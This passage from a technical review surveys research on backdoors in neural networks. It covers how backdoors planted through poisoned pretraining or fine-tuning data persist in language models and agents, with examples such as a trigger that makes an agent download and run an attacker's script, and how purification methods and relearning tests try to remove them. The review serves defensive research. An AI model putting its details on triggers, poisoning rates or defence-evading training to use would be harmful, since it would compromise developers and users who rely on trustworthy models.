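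Each figure comes from only 100 triggered inputs, so a change from 7% to 8% is a single input, and a measured 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The table is decent evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning does not remove the backdoor behavior that remains after SFT, but weak evidence that it strengthens a backdoor.

Whether a backdoor counts as having persisted can also depend on where the trigger appears. Under the thresholds Huang and colleagues set for an agent's recorded actions, the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor persisted when the trigger came at a random point but was gone when it came at the earliest point.

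### How large the steps are

How much a backdoor fades can depend on the learning rate. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) varies it for a backdoored model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written words. After 25 epochs of clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 99% or 100% at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003, with or without weight decay. At 0.0001, the ASR was 33% without weight decay, 69% with a weight decay of 0.01 and 0% with 0.1.

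The paper attributes the erosion to strong regularisation (settings such as weight decay that restrain the weights), but the run without any weight decay still lost two-thirds of its ASR. The three results also don't follow the strength of the weight decay, which suggests that chance differences between runs matter a good deal. The effect of the learning rate is much clearer. The backdoor installations listed in the paper used a rate of 0.00003, and a user who fine-tuned at that rate or lower would have left the backdoor intact.

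Clean training for 25 epochs did little to remove the backdoor from the reasoning models, while 3,000 steps erased most of it from Zhan and colleagues' programming agents. The difference may come from how much the models had left to learn. The backdoored reasoning models already answered between 98.5% and 100% of clean questions correctly, so clean examples gave them few errors to correct and the gradients were probably tiny. The programming agents failed most of their tasks, so fine-tuning had far more to change.

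Plain backdoors in small language models can fade even faster. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, clean fine-tuning on the same task reduced the persistence of baseline BadNets-style backdoors to 0% in one model and below 5% in another.

### Backdoors from poisoned pretraining data

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant with SFT, often followed by preference training, which teaches the model to favour the answers people prefer. A common preference training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. An attacker who can tamper only with the pretraining text needs a backdoor that survives all of this training.

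Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive later clean training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Each poisoned document imitated a chat in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant behaved as the attacker wished. Because an attacker would not know the developer's chat format, the researchers used the formats of five other models. They then applied SFT and DPO with clean data.

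They tried three backdoors:

- A denial-of-service backdoor made the model answer in gibberish. After SFT and DPO, poisoned models did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their output was as coherent as that of clean models.
- A context-extraction backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could contain private instructions. This also survived. Above 1 billion parameters, the poisoned models leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
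- A jailbreak backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones.

A fourth attack, which biased the models towards certain products or false claims, also survived, but it had no trigger and so was not a backdoor. The team also tested the denial-of-service backdoor at lower poisoning rates. It still clearly survived when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

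It is unclear whether the jailbreak backdoor faded or never formed properly, because Zhang and colleagues had no attack success rate from before the later training. Souly and colleagues explain that a model fresh from pretraining continues harmful text even without a trigger, so nobody can tell whether a jailbreak backdoor works until safety training has taught the model to refuse. In a sample from before SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model already rambled instead of giving harmful instructions. After SFT and DPO, the trigger still had an effect, but it often made the models incoherent instead of jailbreaking them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which saw only about 5% of a full pretraining run, were too weak to learn the behaviour.

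In a 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues extended the attack from chatbots to agents. They pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, then used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to train them to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. One trigger is a string of rare punctuation marks. The other is any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear on the target's computer without the attacker's help.

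Poisoned documents that imitated chats, as in the 2024 study, produced a much weaker backdoor than a new kind that states the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software repair. Hu and colleagues designed the prose version to transfer to situations absent from the poison, so it is not an ordinary backdoor. It held up very well in the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, where its success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare-punctuation trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

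These percentages are not comparable with the ASRs above, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the attacker's command. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)³², so a score of 92.7% requires a p of only about 8%. The true average could be much higher, since some prompts may succeed nearly every time and others never. By the same formula, the 20% that Zhan and colleagues measured in their 7-billion-parameter model would become 99.9%. The two backdoors may therefore differ less in durability than in their reported scores.

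The study also shows a limit of the persistence ratio. The backdoor's success rate was low immediately after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests, and it rose once SFT taught that format. Dividing the later rate by the earlier one would make it look as if the developer's clean training had strengthened the backdoor, which had probably been there all along.

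Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, supply the missing measurement for jailbreaks. They planted the backdoor during SFT, with the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" as the trigger. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2%) gave an ASR above 90%. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then brought the ASR close to zero in all four models they tested, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. PPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards the answers people would prefer. In the smallest model, the ASR after DPO was 0% even with 4% poison.

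All three teams used data from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between answers, judged on helpfulness or harmlessness. Training on it removed a working jailbreak, but DPO on it barely affected the agents' malicious command, and the gibberish backdoor also survived. This fits the earlier evidence that clean training works best against a backdoor when it teaches the opposite of the attacker's output. HH-RLHF contains many examples of how to respond to harmful requests and presumably none about downloading scripts. The comparison is loose because the jailbreak was implanted with 90 examples late in training, while the other two backdoors came from about 100 million tokens of pretraining text.

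Sanderson and colleagues call their backdoor deactivated rather than eliminated because it returned when they also poisoned the preference data. For DPO this is weak evidence, because poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave the smallest model an ASR of 92.8% without any earlier poison, so much of the returning behaviour could have been new. The PPO runs are stronger evidence, because poisoned preference data had almost no effect there unless the model already had the backdoor from SFT.

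## Can fine-tuning, pruning or distillation clean a backdoored network?

A defender trying to purify a suspect network usually has its weights and some clean data, often 1% to 5% of the size of the original training set, but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's chosen output. A defender who knew the trigger could train the network on triggered inputs with correct labels, which Min and colleagues call exact purification. Without the trigger, the defender can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate, so they have to disrupt the backdoor without being able to check whether it still works, and stop before clean accuracy falls much.

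Most tests use a ResNet-18 or a close variant and the CIFAR-10 dataset, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Clean data equal to 5% of the training set is 2,500 images, and 1% is 500.

### What plain fine-tuning costs

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested plain fine-tuning with 2,500 clean images against ten attacks. The average ASR fell from 95.7% to 38.8%, but the results varied widely by attack. The ASR dropped to 11% or lower for five attacks, including BadNets, and stayed above 65% for four. For one of those four, Blended, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, it fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

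To find out why, the team examined the 512 neurons in the network's last convolutional layer. The network already fitted the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights barely moved. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the others.

Other teams ran the same test on Blended and got very different results. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) still reports an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs on clean data. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, and Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, removed much more of the backdoor with far fewer clean images. The table shows plain fine-tuning against Blended on CIFAR-10, ordered by loss of clean accuracy.

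| Study | Clean images | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2,500 | 99.9% | 96.1% | 0.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,500 | 97.7% | 82.2% | 1.0 |
| Wu and Wang, learning rate 0.01 | 500 | 100% | 47.2% | 2.7 |
| Wu and Wang, learning rate 0.02 | 500 | 100% | 10.2% | 5.8 |
| Karim and colleagues | 500 | 100% | 4.8% | 6.5 |

Fine-tuning that lowered clean accuracy more also removed more of the backdoor. This comparison is rough because the networks and settings differ between studies, but Wu and Wang found the same pattern when they changed only the learning rate between their two runs. This fits the idea that a backdoor survives while the weights stay close to the attacker's values. Moving the weights further harms both the backdoor and performance on the ordinary task, and the more elaborate methods try to harm only the backdoor.

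Plain fine-tuning removes backdoors better when the network has something new to learn. Sha and colleagues took a CIFAR-100 classifier with a BadNets backdoor and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs. They also tested a backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into general-purpose features for other classifiers. Training only a new classifier on top left the ASR at 99.8%, while training the whole network reduced it to 12.7% in one epoch.

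### Larger steps

Sha and colleagues' own method, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again. After about ten epochs, the peak drops to 0.001. The large steps make the network forget the trigger, while the small ones preserve its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the method cut the ASR of the Blended attack from 99.7% to 8.2% and left clean accuracy at 93.7%. The researchers note that the remaining ASR is about what the network's predictions on clean images would give, so the method may have fully removed the backdoor behaviour.

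That experiment used the whole clean training set, which few defenders have. The method still worked with a fifth of the set, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.4%, but with a tenth the ASR was 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 made the method work with little data but, as usual, reduced clean accuracy. With a tenth of the data, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.9% at the lower peak and 88.1% at the higher one.

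### Smoother loss surfaces

Karim and colleagues measured the sharpest curvature of the loss on clean data around a trained network's weights, given by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. It was about 20 for a clean network and 616 for one with a backdoor called TrojanNet. Five other attacks also gave high values. They attribute this to the backdoored network having to fit two kinds of data at once, which leaves it in a narrow valley of the loss surface. They conjecture that moving the network to a smoother place removes the backdoor.

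Their method retrains only the last layer, which has 5,120 weights in the CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary gradient descent on that layer barely helped, and left BadNets at 98%. They replaced it with natural gradient descent, whose update is

change in θ = −α F⁻¹ ∇L

where θ stands for the layer's weights, α is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and F is the Fisher information matrix. F measures how much the network's predictions change when the weights change in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse lengthens the steps in directions that hardly affect predictions on clean data. A backdoor is likely to sit in just those directions if its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the clean one, which may be why the method works. An extra penalty holds the weights that matter most for clean predictions close to their old values.

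With 500 clean images, the method cut the ASR of Blended from 100% to 0.4% and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 91.2%. Over 13 attacks, the ASR fell by 95 points on average and clean accuracy by 3.3. The hardest case was a composite attack, whose ASR only fell from 93.2% to 24.6%. The method also held up on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, where the ASR fell by 94 points on average and clean accuracy by 3.9. (The results there for two of the six attacks are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.)

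These results support the method more than they support its explanation. Curvature and ASR fell together, but the purified TrojanNet network had a curvature of 2.7, well below the clean network's 20, and was no more accurate than a clean network. Smoothness is evidently a poor indicator that a network has no backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues also aim for a smooth region, using sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, it looks for the small change to the weights that would raise the clean loss most, calculates the gradient at the changed weights, and applies it to the original ones. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. Their version lets the change be larger for larger weights, because neurons involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights.

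Using the same 2,500 images with which plain fine-tuning had failed, the method reduced the average ASR over ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%. For Blended, ASR fell to 4.9%, and clean accuracy fell by one point, the same drop as with plain fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues tested the method themselves, ASR for Blended ended at 11.6%, slightly worse but still a large improvement.

An attacker can prepare for this defence by installing the backdoor with sharpness-aware training, as Wei and colleagues did, so that the network is already in a flat region of the loss landscape when the defender receives it. At the strongest setting, the Blended attack still succeeded 91.9% of the time after sharpness-aware fine-tuning, compared with 82.2% after plain fine-tuning. The sharp valleys that Karim and colleagues measured therefore seem to come from the way attackers normally train.

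### Moving away from the starting weights

Wei and colleagues' own defence, distance-driven detoxification, looks for the weights furthest from those the attacker supplied, among all weights that keep the clean loss below a limit ε. In practice, it minimises

−d + λ · max(0, L_c − ε)

where d is the distance travelled, L_c is the clean loss and λ sets how heavily to punish a clean loss above the limit. They set ε to 0.1, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 90%.

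The method measures the distance d over only the final linear layer, because including all the weights would let the network overfit the few clean images. It also holds the overall size of that layer's weights fixed, because multiplying them all by the same number would otherwise produce a large distance without changing any classification.

With 2,500 clean images, the method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Blended from 99.9% to 0.2% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.3%. Computer-generated images worked about as well as real ones. Against the flat-region attack, the method reduced Blended's ASR from 99.8% to 2.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. The results depend on the balance between the method's two goals. With λ at 40 instead of 10, which favours clean accuracy, Blended kept an ASR of 23.4%. The flat-region attack was designed against methods that seek smoothness,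 so a backdoor built to survive a large shift in the final layer would be a harder test.

### Pruning idle neurons

Pruning tries to remove the backdoor's neurons instead of retraining them. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean data through the network, records each neuron's average activity in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The first deletions have no effect because those neurons respond to neither kind of input. Later deletions remove neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate drops sharply. The defender stops when clean accuracy starts to fall.

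Pruning was tested on a face recogniser with sunglasses as the trigger, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector that misread signs with a sticky note on them. When the defender stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, 77% to 13% for speech and 98% to 35% for signs. The rate fell sharply only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the pruned layer's neurons.

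Pruning assumes that the backdoor is in dormant neurons, but the attacker decides how to train the network. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can make ordinary and triggered inputs use the same small group of neurons and leave the rest idle as decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons then deletes only decoys. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the attack success rate fell. The trigger can also work through how strongly a neuron responds, which a ranking by average activity on clean data wouldn't show.

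Hiding the backdoor among active neurons exposes it to fine-tuning, however, because clean data then produce gradients for those neurons. Fine-pruning therefore prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. On the speech network, fine-tuning alone reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 77% to 43.5%. Fine-pruning reduced it to 2% and lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 98.8%. For the version with decoys, the success rate fell from 78% to 52% with fine-tuning alone and to 0% with fine-pruning. Fine-pruning was less complete on traffic signs, where the success rate was still 28.8% for the ordinary attack and 36.6% for the one with decoys. The attacker there only wanted some wrong answer, which is easier to get than a particular one.

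Fine-pruning did worse against later attacks and in later tests. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that can force any class the attacker chooses. However many neurons the defender pruned, the attack's ASR fell by less than the network's clean accuracy. Results also vary widely for a single attack. In tests on the same type of network with 2,500 clean images, Zhu and colleagues found that Blended had an ASR of 8.3% after fine-pruning, while Wei and colleagues found 99.3%.

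Liu and colleagues had tested fine-pruning only on convolutional networks and warned that it might not apply to others. Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested it on networks that recognise spoken commands. In a ResNet, it lowered the average attack success rate from 91.7% to 25.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 31.6%. In a recurrent network, which processes sound in sequence, the attack success rate stayed near 80% and clean accuracy fell by 24 points. Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons behind the backdoor in these models had larger gradients on clean inputs than neurons not involved in it, so dormancy was a poor guide to which neurons to prune. They instead fine-tuned with a penalty on large gradients, which left the ResNet with an attack success rate of 9.7% and clean accuracy of 90.4%.

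### Pruning sensitive neurons

To find a different sign of the backdoor, Wu and Wang change each neuron's weights and bias by a small percentage, choosing the changes that most raise the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones under changes of the same size, and most of the errors were predictions of the attacker's chosen class, though no image contained the trigger. This suggests that the neurons most sensitive to such changes carry the backdoor.

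Their method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It then adjusts the masks to minimise

α · (clean loss) + (1 − α) · (clean loss under the worst small changes)

where α balances ordinary accuracy against stability. At the end, the method deletes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold, and no fine-tuning follows. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images are enough to set the masks. In Wu and Wang's experiments, the ASR of Blended fell from 100% to 0.5% and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%.

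Other researchers had mixed success with it. On CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues reduced Blended's attack success rate (ASR) to 3.8%, but Zhu and colleagues reduced it only to 57.4% and Wei and colleagues to 84.9%. One possible reason is that a defender must choose the threshold without knowing the ASR. The method also did worse on larger problems. On ImageNet, Karim and colleagues found that it left BadNets with an ASR of 43.3% and lowered clean accuracy by more than eight points. They suggest that the right neurons are harder to identify in large networks, so the method deletes the wrong ones.

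### Distillation

Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. If the teacher has a backdoor but the student trains only on the teacher's answers to clean inputs, the student is not trained to copy the reaction to the trigger. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) proposes this as a defence. It needs clean images but no labels, since the teacher supplies the answers. The images don't have to belong to any of the network's classes, because the teacher's probabilities for each class are still informative.

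The two-weight model from earlier shows why distillation into a new student can succeed where fine-tuning fails. If clean inputs never contain the trigger feature, the weight on that feature receives no gradient. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the attacker's weight of 5 in place, while a new student's weight starts at zero and stays there, so the student never learns the backdoor.

If clean inputs contain a faint trace of the trigger, the effects reverse. Fine-tuning towards correct answers slowly shrinks the attacker's weight. Distillation copies the teacher's slightly wrong answers, which reflect that weight, so given enough steps the student would end up with the same weight of 5. Whether distillation cleans a network therefore depends heavily on whether the data contains anything like the trigger.

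*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) avoids training a new network. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on a few clean images and uses it as the teacher. The student is the backdoored network, which trains on clean images with an added penalty when its internal activity concentrates on different parts of the image from the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 2,500 images. Against an attack called Trojan, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 5.8%, compared with 35.5% after plain fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. Against the Blended attack, the ASR was still 55.0% after the defense, and 97.7% in a test by Wei and colleagues. The teacher is made by plain fine-tuning, so where that fails, the teacher presumably still has the backdoor.

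### When the student inherits the backdoor

Attackers have exploited distillation's dependence on data. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) argues that clean-data distillation inevitably erases artificial triggers, because the student never sees them. Its attack searches for patterns that already occur in ordinary images and uses them as triggers, so the victim's own clean data transmit the backdoor. *INK* (2023) also attacks distillation, by turning the teacher into a source of wrong labels. Its attack success rate was about as high in the student as in the teacher, or higher. The experiments included students with the same architecture as the teacher and with a different one, and training data that were the same as the teacher's, similar, or different.

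Distillation probably doesn't always remove a backdoor, even when the trigger wasn't designed to survive it. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) found that when teacher and student had similar structures, students trained by a comparison method kept most of the backdoor. A student trained with the paper's own defence still kept more than 10%. The paper's explanation is that a similar student absorbs more of the teacher's "dark knowledge", the information in the probabilities the teacher assigns to wrong classes.

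Distillation without real data is even riskier. In the version *DHBE* (2023) describes, a generator network produces inputs on which student and teacher disagree, and the student learns to match the teacher on them. This continues until the student imitates the teacher over the whole range of possible inputs, including those that contain the trigger. *DHBE* restricts the student to keep it from inheriting the backdoor.

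Distillation from a clean teacher can also produce a backdoored student. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) poisons the distillation data with images that contain the trigger and have been altered so that a clean teacher assigns them to the attacker's class. The student learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attack worked with 10% of the data poisoned.

### Do the image results hold for language models?

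Plain fine-tuning is also unreliable on language and vision-language models. In the small language models that Cui and colleagues studied, it nearly erased simple backdoors but hardly affected others. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested it on models that answer in text about images. In LLaVA, on the task of describing photographs, clean fine-tuning left the ASR above 83% for five of six attacks. In Qwen3-VL, on questions about images, it cut the ASR of the Blended attack to 0.2%, but the score on clean inputs fell from 83.6 to 8.7. The CIFAR-10 table and the Llama replication show the same trade-off, though it was far milder on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning also gave unpredictable results in the vision-language models.

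*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found that neither fine-tuning alone nor pruning followed by fine-tuning noticeably weakened a backdoor in a text retriever, a language model that finds documents for an AI agent to read. The backdoor made the retriever return bad documents for triggered queries, so the agent's answers on the HotpotQA question set scored 25.6 for those queries and 54.0 for ordinary ones. After five epochs of fine-tuning on 27,500 clean samples, the scores were 25.5 and 55.5. Deleting the smallest 30% of the weights and then fine-tuning for 20 epochs gave 25.5 and 54.2. Pruning by weight size is cruder than the activity-based pruning used in fine-pruning, so this result is weak evidence about fine-pruning.

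Results for image and language models match most closely on distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors for large language models mostly did not pass to students. The researchers suspected this was because the triggers rarely occur in the distillation data. When they designed triggers around the data a user was likely to choose, the backdoors did transfer. The attacker needed some knowledge of that data, but data from an overlapping subject area was enough.

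It is less clear what happens in distillation when the data are unrelated to the backdoor. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) sets up a test in which a backdoored teacher generates number sequences or answers to everyday prompts. The student learns either from this text or from the teacher's full probabilities, which contain more information that could carry a backdoor.

Researchers have mostly developed the stronger image methods, such as natural-gradient, sharpness-aware and distance-driven tuning, on classifiers, where a few thousand labelled images cover the whole task. A clean sample of that size covers very little of what a general-purpose language model can do, so a defender could easily damage abilities that the sample doesn't test. Researchers working on language models have therefore turned to other resources. *Lethe* (2025) describes Fine-mixing, which blends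 the backdoored weights with those of a clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes on a small clean set. This doesn't help a developer whose only pretrained copy came from the suspect supplier.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plato's Form* that most existing defences for language models need unrealistic extras, such as clean data for the user's task or knowledge of the trigger. They instead edit the weights directly, suppressing components that resemble stored prototypes of backdoors. They report that this did better than six other defences against six attacks and left models without a backdoor stable. The vision-language study also edits weights. It fine-tunes a copy on just 64 clean samples to approximate a clean model, then removes the directions that the backdoor had taken over. The ASR fell to 0% in every setting tested, and the quality of the photograph descriptions often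 improved. Both claims come from the methods' inventors, and adversarial neuron pruning also looked close to perfect until other teams tried it.

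## Does a cleaned model still contain the backdoor?

A cleaned network with an attack success rate (ASR) near zero may need only a small change before it responds to the trigger again. A relearning test checks for this by retraining the network on a few poisoned examples and comparing how fast the backdoor returns with how fast a network that was never backdoored learns it. If the backdoor returns much faster, this suggests that the cleaned network has kept something from the attacker's training.

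### Five purification methods and a handful of poisoned images

Min and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers. They planted four backdoors in ResNet-18 networks by poisoning 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The first two were BadNets and Blended, with random noise as Blended's second picture. The third, SSBA, adds a different faint pattern to each image. The fourth, the label-consistent attack (LC), poisons only images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so no label looks wrong.

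They then purified the networks with five methods. The last section described two of them, adversarial neuron pruning and sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Feature-shift tuning, an earlier method from the same team, pushes the last layer's weights away from the attacker's values. I-BAU searches for small image changes that cause the network to make errors and trains it to resist them. BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and fine-tunes the network on correctly labeled images that carry it. Every purified network had an ASR below 6%.

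Next, the team retrained each network for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which were poisoned. The table gives the ASR afterwards, with the number of poisoned images under each attack's name. It also includes exact purification, which needs the real trigger, for comparison.

| Network before retraining | BadNets (5 images) | Blended (1 image) | SSBA (10 images) | LC (2 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
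| Never had a backdoor | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Feature-shift tuning | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Across the researchers' experiments, which also covered other networks and image collections, recovery averaged about 82% after neuron pruning and 85% after feature-shift tuning. In one of the exceptions, the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training images, and a network that neuron pruning had cleaned of the Blended backdoor ended at 0.8%, lower than the 2.8% of a clean network. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors in treated networks without retraining, by changing only the inputs, as did Zhu and colleagues in the study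 that proposed the neuron-activity score.

### Why the test needs two comparisons

The poisoned images in a relearning test also teach the backdoor, so measuring how much of the final ASR comes from the original backdoor requires a clean network for comparison. Min and colleagues used five images for BadNets because ten would have significantly raised a clean network's ASR too. The test therefore works only with enough poison to reactivate an old backdoor and too little to implant a new one. This also limits the practical danger it reveals. An attacker who can slip poisoned images into later training needs fewer of them if the network was backdoored before, but for BadNets on CIFAR-10 the difference may be only a few images.

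Networks that start from the attacker's weights do not always relearn the backdoor quickly after purification. Exact purification started from the same weights as the other five methods, and its networks passed the test, so the other methods' failures were avoidable.

The reason exact purification passed is less clear. The defender put the real trigger on 10% of the fine-tuning images and trained for 20 epochs with correct labels, which taught the network to ignore the trigger. Retraining then had to undo this before it could teach the attacker's label. This may be why Blended reached only 4.9% after exact purification and 8.1% in the clean network, though the difference is small. Exact purification is a good standard for resistance to relearning, but its result doesn't prove that it removed every trace of the backdoor.

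### The straight line back to the backdoored network

Min and colleagues explain the failures with linear mode connectivity, a way of studying the loss between two trained networks. Let W_b be the weights of the backdoored network and W_p those of the purified one. Every point on the straight line between them is also a network:

W(t) = (1 − t) W_b + t W_p

Two networks are linearly connected if the error does not rise along the line between them. The researchers measured the backdoor error, which is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR), at many values of t along the line from the backdoored network (t = 0) to the purified one (t = 1).

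The backdoor error rose steeply between the backdoored network and each purified one, while the error on clean images hardly changed. Min and colleagues conclude that the backdoored and purified networks lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the backdoor error must rise somewhere on any line from an ASR near 100% to one near zero. The location of the rise is more useful. With exact purification, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until more than about 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the other methods, it exceeded 20% when only a little over half did. The backdoor error stayed high all along the lines between the exactly purified network and the other purified networks. Min and colleagues infer that the ordinary methods reach the right region but stop too close to its edge.

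In the two-weight model from earlier, how far a defender reduces w2 affects how easily the backdoor returns, even when the ASR is zero. The attacker's weights are (1, 5), and the backdoor works when the triggered output, w1 + w2, is above 3. Suppose one defender reduces w2 to 1.9 and another reduces it to 0. The triggered outputs are 2.9 and 1, so the ASR is zero in both networks. On the line back to the attacker's weights, the backdoor starts working at t = 0.97 in the first network and at t = 0.6 in the second. Retraining both on a triggered input with the attacker's target of 6 and a step size of 0.1 raises the first network's output above 3 after one step and the second's after three.

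### Path-aware minimisation

Fine-tuning on reconstructed triggers, as BTI does, should imitate exact purification, but it stops too early. Once the network classifies those images correctly, the loss is nearly zero and the weights hardly move. Min and colleagues' remedy, path-aware minimisation, calculates the gradient at a different point. If W is the current network and d = W_b − W is the direction back to the backdoored one, each step is

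W ← W − η ∇L(W + ρ d/‖d‖)

where η is the learning rate, ρ is the distance to step back along the line, and L is the loss on clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, so the loss there is larger and its gradient keeps pushing W away. Sharpness-aware training also shifts the point, but not towards the attacker's weights in particular.

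On CIFAR-10, path-aware minimisation left the ResNet-18 networks with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.2%, which rose to 4.6% after the relearning test. With exact purification, the average ASR rose from 1.3% to 2.2%. Average clean accuracy was 94.6% before purification and 92.7% after. The direction in which purification shifts the model seems to matter, because combining BTI's reconstructed triggers with sharpness-aware training gave an ASR of 92% to 100% after retraining.

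The method worked less well on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The average ASR there after retraining was 7.5%, and for SSBA it was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% in a clean network. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they report an average below 4.5% on all three image collections. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet also fell by about five points, more than the roughly two points they describe.

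A defender has to choose ρ without seeing the attack success rate (ASR). For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 cut the ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 2.7% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, stays above a floor such as 92%. But their CIFAR-10 experiments used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't match ρ to it.

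### Does fast relearning prove that a trace remains?

In the two-weight model, a network that reached the weights (1, 1.9) by chance, without ever being attacked, would also relearn the backdoor in one step. The relearning test measures only where the weights are, so their history has to be inferred. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Min and colleagues' results, since purification started from the attacker's weights and the clean networks learned almost nothing from the same images. If w2 is 1.9 because the attacker set it to 5 and the defender stopped early, the leftover 1.9 is itself a trace of the attack, so being near the old weights is hardly a competing explanation.

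A more serious alternative explanation is that purification makes a network easy to backdoor in general. Neither of the two comparisons rules this out, because the clean network never went through purification and exact purification trained the network on the trigger itself. A further control would be to retrain a purified network on a trigger it had never seen. If it learned the new backdoor as quickly as the old one, fast relearning would not be evidence that a trace of the old backdoor remained.

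Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built controls of this kind for invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", in the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. One version of the model was trained on the fact, another on the same name and answer in separate sentences, and a third on a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained all three on about 3,000 other facts and, after 100 steps of that training, retrained them on the original one. The version trained on the fact needed about 0.7 fewer update steps than the one trained only on its parts, a saving of about 18% of the roughly four steps that a completely new fact took. The version trained on the wrong answer had no advantage, so practice with the question did not explain the saving.

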